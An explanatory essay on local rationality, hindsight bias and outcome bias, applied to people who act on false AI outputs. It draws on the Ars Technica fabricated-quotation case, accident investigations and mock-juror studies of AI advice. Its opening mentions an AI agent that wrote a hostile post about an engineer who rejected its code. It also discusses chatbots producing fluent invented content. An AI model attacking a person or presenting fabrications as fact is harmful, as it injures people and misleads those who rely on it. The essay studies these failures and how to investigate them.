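# Local rationality and the decision to rely on AI outputs before a failure

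## What does it mean to say that a decision was locally rational?

Local rationality is the principle that people act reasonably given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at the time, even when the act proves wrong. It grew out of research on accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where investigators use it to explain conduct that a report might otherwise attribute to human error. The same kind of explanation is now needed when people act on an AI system's output and later learn that it was false.

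On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had blogged about an AI agent that wrote a hostile post about him after he rejected its code. The article quoted sentences that Shambaugh had never written and that an AI tool had produced. In Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the quotations a serious failure of the site's standards and cited its written policy on AI. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), the site then fired Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter and one of the article's two authors. An explanation that says only that a reporter broke a rule is an error attribution, because it names a person's mistake and stops there.

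Edwards told it differently in a statement reprinted in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He had COVID, had missed two days of work that week, and was finishing the piece in bed with a fever and very little sleep. A draft existed from Thursday, and on Friday he was adding material from a new post by Shambaugh. He tried an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim passages for his outline. The tool blocked the text under its content policy because the post described harassment, so he pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why. At some point in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase instead of Shambaugh's words. He put it in his notes, mistook it for a quotation, and did not check it against the blog.

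Edwards wanted the exact words and looked for a tool that would extract them. Nobody in this sequence decided to publish invented quotations. Luke Plunkett, who wrote the Aftermath piece, objected that the blog post was only a couple of pages of plain English and that checking a quotation is basic to the job. That is a fair criticism of the decision, but to understand why Edwards skipped the check, we have to ask how necessary it looked to a feverish man who believed his notes already held the original wording. Edwards's statement is evidence to weigh with some care, since he wrote it after the fact and with his reputation at stake.

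### From Simon to the accident investigators

The idea starts in economics. Economists had long worked with an idealised decision maker who has complete information, foresees every consequence and can calculate which option is best. Herbert Simon wanted to replace this figure with one who had the information and computing power of real organisms, and he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this proposal in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The same entry illustrates the problem with the ideal using an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In Simon's account, real people "satisfice", meaning they settle for a method or an option that is good enough.

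Local rationality also draws on the computer scientist Allen Newell's 1982 principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action, even if the action is not the best one.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) combined the two ideas in *Behind Human Error*, a report on accidents and computerised equipment. They argued that people do follow Newell's principle, but notice only some of the data, have limited knowledge, recall only part of it, and often have conflicting goals. Within those limits, people's behaviour is "rational, though possibly erroneous", and they called this rationality "local". Their main argument is that finding evidence, interpreting it and fitting it to other evidence all take effort. Evidence also arrives over time and mixed with noise, and a deadline may force a decision before all of it is in.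 A person can therefore attend to only part of what might be relevant.

Woods and colleagues don't treat these limits as human defects that call for a machine to take over, because machines also have finite memory and time. Woods and Cook (1999), in *Perspectives on Human Error*, cite experiments by Payne, Bettman and Johnson in which shortcuts even led to more correct choices under time pressure. The same habits that make someone good at a job on most days lead them to mistakes on a few. Woods and Cook say the investigator has to work out how things would have looked to anyone in the same situation.

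Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, made local rationality the core of a five-step method for investigators. He argued that they should stop asking where people went wrong and ask why an action or assessment made sense to them at the time. He also stated the principle more strongly than earlier writers such as Woods and colleagues, who called it an assumption. Dekker calls it one of the most important empirical regularities in his field, and argues that what people do has to make sense to them because otherwise they would not do it. The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL adopted the principle in its white paper *Systems Thinking for Safety* (2014), but says it holds "in most cases". These differences matter because the stronger the wording, the easier it is to object that no conceivable act could count against the principle.

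The white paper also points out that people readily grant local rationality to themselves but judge everyone else by a different test. Regulators outside aviation have since taken up the idea. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Local Rationality* advises companies to consider it when they design decision procedures as well as after an accident, and to ask whether their investigators have the training to apply it.

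### Two views of human error

Dekker presents the principle as part of a larger disagreement about human error. On what he calls the old view, human error causes most accidents. The engineered system is basically safe, unreliable people threaten it, and managers improve safety by selecting and training people, automating tasks and enforcing discipline. On the new view, error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, so it needs to be explained. People at work have to meet several goals at once and create safety as they go, and their mistakes are systematically linked to their tools and tasks.

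The disagreement predates the labels. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found wide differences between observers generally. The method required observers to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against a hairline in the telescope, and people did this differently. Woods and Cook remark that firing Kinnebrook left the task as hard as before. Their other case comes from 1947, when investigations of military crashes had blamed pilots. Fitts and Jones looked at the cockpits and found that pilots fairly often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, particularly when they were busy, and that the design of displays and controls made these mistakes predictable. Pilots usually caught the mistakes in time, and changing the equipment changed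 their performance.

Both cases support the new view, but Woods and Cook chose them for that purpose, and a redesign that works does not prove that individuals never differ in care or skill. Inquiries that take the old view reliably end early. Fisher wrote that the Ars Technica episode appeared to be an isolated incident, after a review of recent work found no other problems. He may well be right, but Dekker warns that once an organisation decides that one unrepresentative person caused a failure, it can leave its beliefs about its own safety unchanged.

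### Knowledge, attention and goals

A decision can be limited by knowledge that people lack or by knowledge that they have but don't think of. Woods and colleagues describe an elderly patient with heart disease who needed an operation to remove a blood clot from an arm. The anaesthetist treated low blood oxygen and very high blood pressure, each with sensible measures. The blood pressure then dropped much further than intended, from about 200 to 90. The patient survived, but turned out to have had a heart attack at some point that day. Reviewers thought that the anaesthetist had probably believed there was too much fluid in the patient's blood vessels when there was too little. High blood sugar, high urine output, and a drug given earlier in the emergency room that makes the body shed water should together have led the anaesthetist to question the fluid level, but apparently did not. Researchers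 call knowledge "inert" when someone knows a fact but the situation does not bring it to mind. Inert knowledge may best explain why a reporter who covered AI for a living, and surely knew that chatbots invent quotations, did not suspect that a quotation was invented.

Attention is a separate limit, because people can miss information in front of them while they are looking elsewhere. In 1995, an American Airlines jet turned left towards high ground shortly before hitting a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The aircraft's manufacturer later listed the signs of the turn, among them a curved path on the map display, about 16 degrees of bank and moving heading indicators. The crew had accepted a change of runway, which in the first officer's words meant they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker uses the case to distinguish available information, which was physically present, from observable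 information, which this crew could have noticed given their tasks and attention. Such a list shows only that information was available. People can also miss errors in a text they are working on. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up. Anyone could have looked them up, but editing a text does not necessarily involve checking its sources.

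Goals can conflict even when people know the facts and have noticed them. For example, a crew may be waiting in a long queue for take-off after having the aircraft's wings de-iced. The de-icing fluid loses its effect with time. If the pilots stay in the queue, ice may build up, but if they go back for more fluid, they lose their place and add to the delay. Woods and colleagues note several crashes in which crews accepted too long a wait and ice contributed. Punctuality and safety were both legitimate goals for those crews, and they conflicted because of where the airport had put the de-icing area.

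Advice from a computer can itself create a conflict. Woods and colleagues were writing about the expert systems of the 1980s and early 1990s, which asked an operator for data and returned a diagnosis, but their analysis still largely applies. The operator is responsible for the outcome, while the program controls the reasoning. Even if the output is called "only advice," she can be blamed for rejecting correct advice, for following wrong advice, or for rightly distrusting the advice but then failing to solve the problem herself. She has to choose which of these risks to take before she knows the outcome, and her choice depends on what she thinks others will forgive.

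### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When an investigator writes that a decision was locally rational, readers tend to hear more than the words support. There are four different claims in the neighbourhood:

- The decision made sense to the person who took it.
- It was reasonable by the standards of their profession.
- It was correct.
- The person does not deserve blame.

The principle of local rationality concerns only what someone knew, noticed and wanted at a particular moment. The evidence for this is whatever shows those things, such as messages, notes, timings and what the person did next. The principle is descriptive. The Stanford entry separates descriptive theories, which explain the judgements people actually make, from normative standards for evaluating them, just as how children do sums is a different subject from the axioms of arithmetic.

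Professional standards are external to the person, and Woods and Cook explicitly say that rationality here does not mean conformity with policies or procedures. Edwards's conduct may have made sense to him and still fallen short of what any editor expects of a quotation. Conversely, one nuclear plant in Woods and colleagues' report required staff to follow written procedures exactly, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so a worker could meet the official standard in full and still do the wrong thing.

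Local rationality also differs from correctness, and a good outcome does not show that a decision was correct. In another of their hospital cases, the anaesthetist in charge one weekend assigned every available colleague, and herself, to emergency operations that were already waiting. That left nobody for a serious trauma case, which came in once or twice a week and which the hospital had to be able to start within ten minutes. She had decent reasons. The waiting patients were urgent, no trauma alert had come in, and clearing the list early in the day would free people for the late evening, when trauma was more likely. No trauma case arrived. If one had, many people would have called her decision a blunder, though her reasons would have been the same. Much of the basis for such judgments is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

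People who agree on why someone acted can still decide either way on whether to blame them, because blame is a moral and organisational question. Edwards explained his actions in detail and, in the same statement, took full responsibility for what he called "a terrible judgement call". His employer dismissed him, and could have done so while accepting his whole explanation. EUROCONTROL also separates explanation from blame, listing local rationality as one of its ten principles and "just culture", which concerns the fair treatment of people after an incident, as another.

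### The sharp end, the blunt end and drift

The people discussed so far have mostly been those who did the work directly. Safety researchers say that such people, including pilots, nurses and reporters, work at the "sharp end". Managers, regulators and suppliers work at the "blunt end", where they control the resources and constraints that people at the sharp end work under. In the Ars Technica case, the blunt end would include the editors who wrote the AI policy and the companies whose tools Edwards used.

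An investigator can easily shift the blame from the operator to the managers and designers and think the investigation is finished. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable against this. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some enlightened people blame the managers and designers, who protest that they had deadlines and budgets and did not know what the consequences would be. A small voice reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they have no good answer. If the operator's action made sense to him, the managers' decisions presumably made sense to them too.

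Many such decisions can add up to drift into failure, in which an organisation moves gradually towards an accident through steps that each seemed sensible at the time. The standard example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the ocean off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in the tail failed. Mechanics had to grease the mechanism regularly. According to BTW Media, the airline did this about every 500 flight hours in 1987 and later every eight months, which by then came to roughly 2,550 hours. Over the same period, the interval between checks for wear grew from about 5,000 hours to about 9,550. A missed greasing therefore had far longer to do damage, and the check that might have revealed the damage came about half as often.

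DEMM's *Extending maintenance intervals* summarises Dekker's theory that accidents like this rarely follow a monumentally bad decision. Scarcity and competition push an organisation along in small increments, and to prevent a repetition one has to understand why each increment made sense to the people who approved it. Analysts of drift need local rationality because, if every step was sensible when taken, no single error explains the crash, and a search for the one bad decision will either fail or blame whoever acted last. BTW Media's analysis shows a limit to this argument. It finds no fault with adjusting maintenance programmes, which airlines do routinely, but it finds no engineering proof that the two longer intervals were safe in combination. An investigator can therefore still point to something that nobody did, but that omission needs the same treatment as the steps themselves, beginning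 with whose job it was to consider both intervals together and whether anything at the time would have prompted them to.

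## Why does knowing that the AI was wrong distort the explanation?

An investigator who looks into a false AI output knows from the start that it was false, which the person who relied on it did not know. Psychologists have found that, besides hindsight bias, this kind of knowledge produces outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. Either bias can distort an account of why someone trusted a chatbot, and good intentions do little to prevent this.

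### How an ending changes the odds

Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias with students in Israel. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving about 370 of them short accounts of events they were unlikely to know. One account concerned a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It mentioned that the Gurkhas were few but brave, that the mountains suited their way of fighting, and that the British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. One group read only the account and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Four other groups also read a sentence that gave one of the endings as the true one, which was false for three of the four groups.

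In one run of the experiment, students who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In every one, students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

He also asked the students to rate how relevant each fact in the account was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. Those who believed that the British had won rated the fact that the officers learned caution late at 5.78, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. This difference matters to investigators at least as much as the shift in the odds, because much of their work is deciding which facts were important, and the students' ratings depended on an ending that was usually invented.

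Fischhoff also tested whether people could ignore the ending once they knew it. He asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The average effect was 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 without that instruction, a difference small enough to be chance. He then asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. That is close to an investigator's task, and the effect was still 8.7 points. In later work, which Woods and Cook summarise, he warned people about the bias and advised them to guard against it, but they still showed it.

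Hindsight also affects the person under investigation. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various results, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica likewise already knew that the quotations were false when he called his own conduct a terrible judgement call. His statement is therefore good evidence of what he did on that Friday, but weaker evidence of how risky it looked to him at the time.

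Later research supports the general tendency more firmly than the original numbers. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average of 0.39 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, covers three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, using the version in which people try to ignore the ending, and found an effect of 0.60. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed, and Seda's team concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Investigators would therefore be mistaken to correct for the bias by subtracting 10.8 points. The bias is probably real, but its size varies with the task for reasons researchers have not identified.

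Fischhoff thought that hindsight, besides being unfair, makes it harder to learn from a failure. People who decide that a failure was plain to see can only blame themselves for missing it. They have little reason to revise the beliefs they held beforehand, since those beliefs now seem to have predicted the failure all along.

### The same decision, graded by its result

Fixing the probabilities in advance can protect an investigator from hindsight bias, but knowing the outcome can still change how the investigator judges the decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 University of Pennsylvania students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. His physician chose a bypass operation that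 would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Everyone had the 8% figure, so the students learned nothing from the patient's death about what the physician could have known. Across the matched cases, decisions with good results scored 0.70 higher than the same decisions with bad results. The gap might have been wider if each student had seen only one version of each case, because many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The students Baron and Hershey asked about this said that results should not count.

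*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap was about 0.8 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other, and it was still 0.64 among people who said that results should not count. When asked whether one ought to take the result into account, participants gave an average answer above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", so most of them apparently saw nothing wrong with what psychologists call a bias.

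Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. If we know only that a bridge fell down, it is reasonable to suspect the engineers. The result becomes weaker evidence as the judge learns more about the decision, and with full information it should count for nothing. Similarly, a false quotation from an AI tool is some reason to suspect carelessness if we know nothing else about the reporter. Once an investigator has the chat log, the notes and the timings, the fact that the quotation was false should not change the verdict on the reporter's thinking, although it is still evidence about the tool.

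Knowing the outcome biases professional reviewers no less than students. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which patients had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury became temporary.

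Two newer experiments suggest that a known result has most influence when the quality of a decision is open to argument. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2023), 62 Dutch supervisors marked the decisions of trainee family doctors in cases with ambiguous diagnoses. They gave the same decisions 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 was a fail. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 doctors who treat emergencies rated care lower after a bad result in three cases out of four. The exception was a headache case in which the researchers had designed the care to be excellent. Decisions to rely on AI will often be open to argument, since few professions have settled how much checking a given output needs.

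### How hindsight gets into an accident report

An investigator's narrative can go wrong in more ways than a reviewer's single numerical rating. Dekker describes three: investigators join scattered fragments into a tidy story, list what people could have done, and judge people against rules and data that the investigators looked up afterwards.

Dekker's main example of a tidy story is the crash near Cali. The official investigators attributed the crew's errors to haste. They cited a four-second exchange in which the captain and first officer agreed to land on a different runway, the captain's request ten minutes earlier to keep the speed up in the descent, and his wish to protect the flight attendants' rest time after a late departure from Miami. Dekker objects that these fragments came from more than half an hour of flying, that each had its own reason, and that the crew's view of the situation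 changed in between. He argues that haste was the investigators' idea, and that once they had it, they searched the recording for more fragments that fit.

He may push this too far, since a first officer's talk of having to scramble is some evidence of hurry. The story should be judged by whether it also fits the parts of the record that nobody quoted.

When an AI system is involved, the evidence is often a chat log, and an investigator can find fragments in a long log to support almost any story. Suppose an analyst has put a wrong figure from a chatbot into a report. The investigator can find the message in which she thanked the chatbot, another in which she asked for a shorter answer, and the moment when she pasted a paragraph without editing it. Together these look like blind trust. The same log may show that she rejected four other answers that afternoon and rewrote her question twice,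 but nobody looks for those passages because they do not lead to the error. Edwards's actions could be misread in the same way. He began by looking for a tool that would give him the exact words, but an investigator could easily combine the fever, the missed days and the unfinished draft into a story about a man cutting corners.

Dekker also criticizes statements that begin "they could have". After a 1994 crash in a sudden change of wind at Charlotte, North Carolina, American investigators wrote that the aircraft could have got through if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a particular thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Such statements can help prevent another crash, but they do not explain why the crew did something else. They also make continuous activity look like a series of choices that people kept getting wrong. Dekker argues that the people involved often did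 not experience a choice at all.

"They could have checked" is true of nearly every false AI output that anyone has relied on, but it is just as true of the correct outputs that the same people used unchecked, so it cannot explain the failure by itself. Whether checking would have been worth the effort beforehand depends on how much work it would have taken and how often the outputs are wrong. The statement is persuasive partly because of an effect that Baron and Hershey found in experiments with gambles, in which people rated the thinking behind a choice lower when the option not chosen turned out well. After a fabricated quotation comes to light, the option not chosen is a check that would certainly have caught it, whereas to Edwards it was a check on something he thought he had copied.

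### The 35 seconds after the birds

A well-known attempt to test a "could have" claim followed the loss of US Airways flight 1549. In January 2009 the aircraft struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Investigators later tested whether he could have reached a runway and saved the aircraft as well.

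The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report on the accident describes simulator tests in which pilots turned towards an airport immediately after the engines failed. They landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable attempts. These pilots knew what was about to happen and what they were supposed to do. The Board noted that an immediate turn left out the time a real crew needs to recognise the bird strike and decide what to do. In one further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, and the aircraft did not reach the runway.

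Nearly half of the immediate returns in the simulations failed, although people sometimes tell the story as though every return had worked until the investigators added the delay. The Board's report describes only one delayed return, so the simulations give no precise odds for a crew that had to think first. They do show how much better an alternative looks in a test when the people being tested already know the answer. An investigator who pastes a suspect quotation into a search engine and finds within ten seconds that it does not exist is like the briefed pilots. Ten seconds is how long the check takes someone who already suspects that quotation. The investigator has to work out how the suspicion would have arisen, and how many other sentences looked equally sound.

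### Rules and warnings found afterwards

Investigators who wonder how anyone could have missed an obvious way out tend to look for the rule the person broke. The Cali report noted that one pilot made an entry in the flight computer without verifying it or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to procedures. Dekker replies that one can nearly always find a mismatch between written guidance and what people did, and that such mismatches also occur when nothing goes wrong. Where no written rule fits, investigators fall back on a general standard such as "good airmanship", which can account for anything.

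Many organisations now require staff to verify AI outputs, and Ars Technica had a written policy that its editor cited. The breach may be all that a conduct investigation needs, but explaining the episode also requires knowing how reporters at the site normally treated their own notes. If most of them copied quotations from their notes without going back to the source, the breach does not distinguish Edwards from colleagues whose notes happened to be right.

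Data can serve the same purpose as rules, as did the manufacturer's list of signs that the Cali crew were turning. The list covered only the signs that were available and did not establish which of them were observable to the crew.

Companies that run chatbots commonly print a short notice near the text box saying that the system can make mistakes and that users should check important information. After a failure, somebody will point out that the warning was on the screen. The notice was available, but it is less clear that it was observable, because it is small, it never changes, and reading an answer doesn't draw the user's eye to it.

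Even if the user did read the notice, it could not have helped them tell correct answers from false ones, because the same notice appears under both. It would have been observable evidence about this particular output only if it had changed with the output, for instance by flagging a quotation that did not appear in the text the user had pasted. Students in Fischhoff's study rated a fact as more relevant when it fitted the ending they had read. Similarly, people who know the answer was false probably see the general notice as a specific warning about it.

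The notice gives someone who uses a chatbot every day to collect quotations a reason to set up a routine for checking them. That bears on how the person or the newsroom arranged the work over months, but it does not explain why one sentence on one afternoon raised no doubt.

### Blame for following or overriding an AI

Researchers have also studied how people judge someone who had advice from an AI system, mostly with mock jurors and imaginary malpractice cases. Legal scholars had worried that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would risk being sued. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this concern with 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

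Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges lean on medical experts instead of juries. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI system, which the hospital used routinely, recommended a dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the averages for the 1,202 American adults:

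| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended standard care | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| AI recommended nonstandard care | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Doctors who followed nonstandard advice, with harmful results, were rated about as highly as doctors who rejected it. Doctors who overrode an AI system that recommended the usual treatment were rated lowest. Tobia and colleagues had found the same pattern. The 248 German physicians in the newer study were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor who rejected standard advice below one who accepted it (5.31 against 6.03). In these experiments, doctors did not receive extra blame for following AI advice that led to a bad result. Because the patient was harmed in every version, the experiments cannot show how much the harm itself lowered the ratings.

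Studies of radiologists look at the opposite mistake, in which the AI system was right and the human overrode it. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented cases to more than 1,300 participants, who tended to hold radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein said that a radiologist in that position could be worse off than one who missed it with no AI involved. The radiologist's eyes and the scan are the same in both cases, but the AI system's finding gives jurors a clue that they know to be correct, much as the manufacturer's list did at Cali.

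In a follow-up from the same group, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a patient with brain damage after a radiologist had missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after it. This difference does not necessarily reflect bias, because a second look is a real difference in care. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, points out that nobody knows whether the double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI system had also missed the abnormality.

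The group had earlier found that jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist when they learned the AI system's error rates. A flag from a system that often raises false alarms is weak evidence, and a radiologist who has seen many of those alarms gives it little weight. A juror who knows only that this flag was correct cannot see how weak the evidence was. Learning the error rate restores some of the uncertainty that the radiologist faced, which simply telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome did not do.

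None of these experiments involved a reporter who took a sentence from a chatbot, and the leniency that mock jurors showed to doctors may not extend to one. The doctors used a system that their hospital had adopted, on a question with no certain answer, whereas Edwards's employer had a policy against what happened and anyone could have looked up the quotation. Within medicine, though, blame is uneven enough to affect what doctors do. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have every incentive not to disagree with AI, because a disagreement that proves wrong will be used against them, and that patients then face extra scans and worry. A doctor who expects this blame has one more reason to go along with the AI, and an investigator who later asks why she did should count avoiding blame among her goals.

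## When does it make sense to act on an AI output without checking it?

People who use AI systems at work act on many outputs without checking them, because the systems would save little time if every output needed a full check. An investigator who sets aside the outcome still has to judge whether skipping a particular check made sense. As with any decision, that depends on the person's knowledge, attention and goals, and simple arithmetic can show whether what the person did fit all three.

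### What the person believes about the tool

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks things up will expect it to fail the way a library catalogue does, by finding nothing. They have no reason to expect a complete, well-written answer that is false. Some lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings had mistaken a chatbot for a search engine. Woods and Cook describe research on how medical students, and even some practising doctors, simplify difficult ideas, including by seeing different things as more alike than they are.

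Users also need some idea of how often the tool is wrong, and published rates can mislead them. In *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a health service for veterans, cites a study of clinical documents written by AI. The study found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, where a hallucination is false or invented content presented as fact. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences that held relevant clinical information.

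If the 1.5% hallucination rate counts sentences, as the omission rate does, and errors fall at random, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination. A doctor could easily take 1.5% to mean that only about one note in 67 contains one. The study classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they might have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

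Most people probably never see a published error rate and instead judge a tool by their own experience, which depends on the errors they happen to notice.

### Why fluent errors go unnoticed

An error prompts a check only if something about it catches the user's attention. In conversation, people often give such signals. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk about incidents at software companies, Reed points out that an engineer who stresses "think" in "I think we should do this" tells her colleagues how sure she is. AI text sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, so readers don't get that signal.

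Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with false answers from AI systems. They note that invented answers can be as fluent and coherent as correct ones, and that people trying to get something done seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

Many users check an AI output only when something about it seems wrong. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them and 51% said they do so selectively. One of them explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". People who check this way catch errors that look odd and miss the fluent ones, yet they can sincerely claim to check the tool's work. An investigator will therefore learn more by asking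 which answer they last checked and what looked wrong with it than by asking "Do you normally check?"

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. But in another experiment, descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues call this evidence promising but limited.

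### What a check competes with

Checking takes time that the person wants for something else. Woods and Cook give the example of an anaesthetist who notices a hint of a problem while preparing a patient for surgery. Further tests would cost money, delay the operation and carry some risk, and they might well find nothing. Some anaesthetists let such hints go, while others order tests on slight grounds, which disrupts the schedule and annoys the surgeons. Someone who checks every AI answer is in much the same position as the second group, since most checks find nothing and colleagues notice the delay.

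In the online experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathology experts relied more on an AI system's suggestions when they were short of time, and also when they felt confident in their decisions. Professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance.

Managers also influence whether staff check AI outputs, often without meaning to. Woods and Cook observe that staff learn how to trade one goal against another from how their organisation reacts to incidents and near misses, and that this lesson can differ from the written policy. For example, an office may require staff to verify every AI summary but measure them on the number of cases they close. Staff who skip the checks then look more efficient than those who follow the policy, until a bad payment comes to light. An investigator therefore needs to see the targets as well as the policy.

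### A rule for testing the explanation

These considerations come together in a simple rule. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c is the cost of checking. The economic model in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) also includes a chance of error, a loss and the effectiveness of checking, but it lets the amount of checking vary, with a cost that rises with the square of the effort.

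To illustrate the rule, suppose a caseworker in a benefits office approves payments based on an AI system's summaries of claimants' files. She has used 200 summaries and has never noticed an error. Before the first one, she thought every error rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely (a uniform prior). With this prior, the chance that the next output is wrong after n outputs with no error is 1/(n + 2). For her, that is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

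Suppose also that reading the whole file would catch a wrong summary eight times out of ten, that a wrong payment costs £1,000, and that reading the file takes £5 worth of her time. A check is then worth about 0.005 × 0.8 × £1,000, or £4. That is less than the £5 it costs, so skipping it makes sense.

The case for not checking was only narrowly favourable, so the investigator can test the explanation against the records. At these prices, a check breaks even when one summary in 160 is wrong. With the same starting beliefs, she would have had reason to read the files until she had seen about 158 clean summaries, and even after 200 she would have had reason to read the file for any payment above about £1,260. If the records show that she read files in her first months and then stopped, or that she still opened them for large payments, her conduct fits the explanation. If she never opened a file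 from her first day, the long run of clean summaries cannot have been the reason, and the investigator has to look for another, such as something her trainer told her.

Now suppose the system's true error rate is 4%. A check is then worth £32, more than six times what it costs. If she noticed every wrong summary, the chance of seeing 200 correct summaries in a row would be about one in 3,500. But she is not reading the files, so she notices only the errors that look odd. If she notices one wrong summary in ten, she has about a 45% chance of seeing no errors in 200 summaries.

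Her mistake was to treat "no error noticed" as "no error". If she had known that she noticed only one error in ten, she should have estimated from the same 200 summaries that about 5% were wrong, and a check would have looked worth about £40. She could not have learned this from the summaries themselves, but her managers could have. If one of them had compared 100 randomly chosen summaries with their files, catching errors eight times out of ten, there would have been a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong summary.

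Investigators can use the rule to test an explanation of someone's decision, even though people don't think this way or do the calculation when deciding. If an investigator writes that someone skipped a check because the tool had always been right, the rule shows what that person must have believed for the explanation to hold, and the investigator can look for evidence of those beliefs. The figures have to come from records made before the failure, because an investigator free to adjust all four could make almost any conduct look sensible.

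The rule's result also depends on whose losses it counts. The office, or a claimant whose payment is wrongly cut, bears the £1,000 loss, while the £5 is the caseworker's own time. Using the office's figures shows whether skipping the check was good for the office. To find out whether it made sense to her, the investigator has to use the consequences as she saw them, including a missed target or a manager's irritation.

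Checking the quotations would have taken Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards a few minutes, and he lost his job for publishing false ones. Skipping the check makes sense only if he thought the chance of an error was close to zero. By his account, he did, because he thought his notes contained Shambaugh's own words. The explanation therefore depends on whether he really believed this, and how much reporters in general trust chatbots has little bearing on it.

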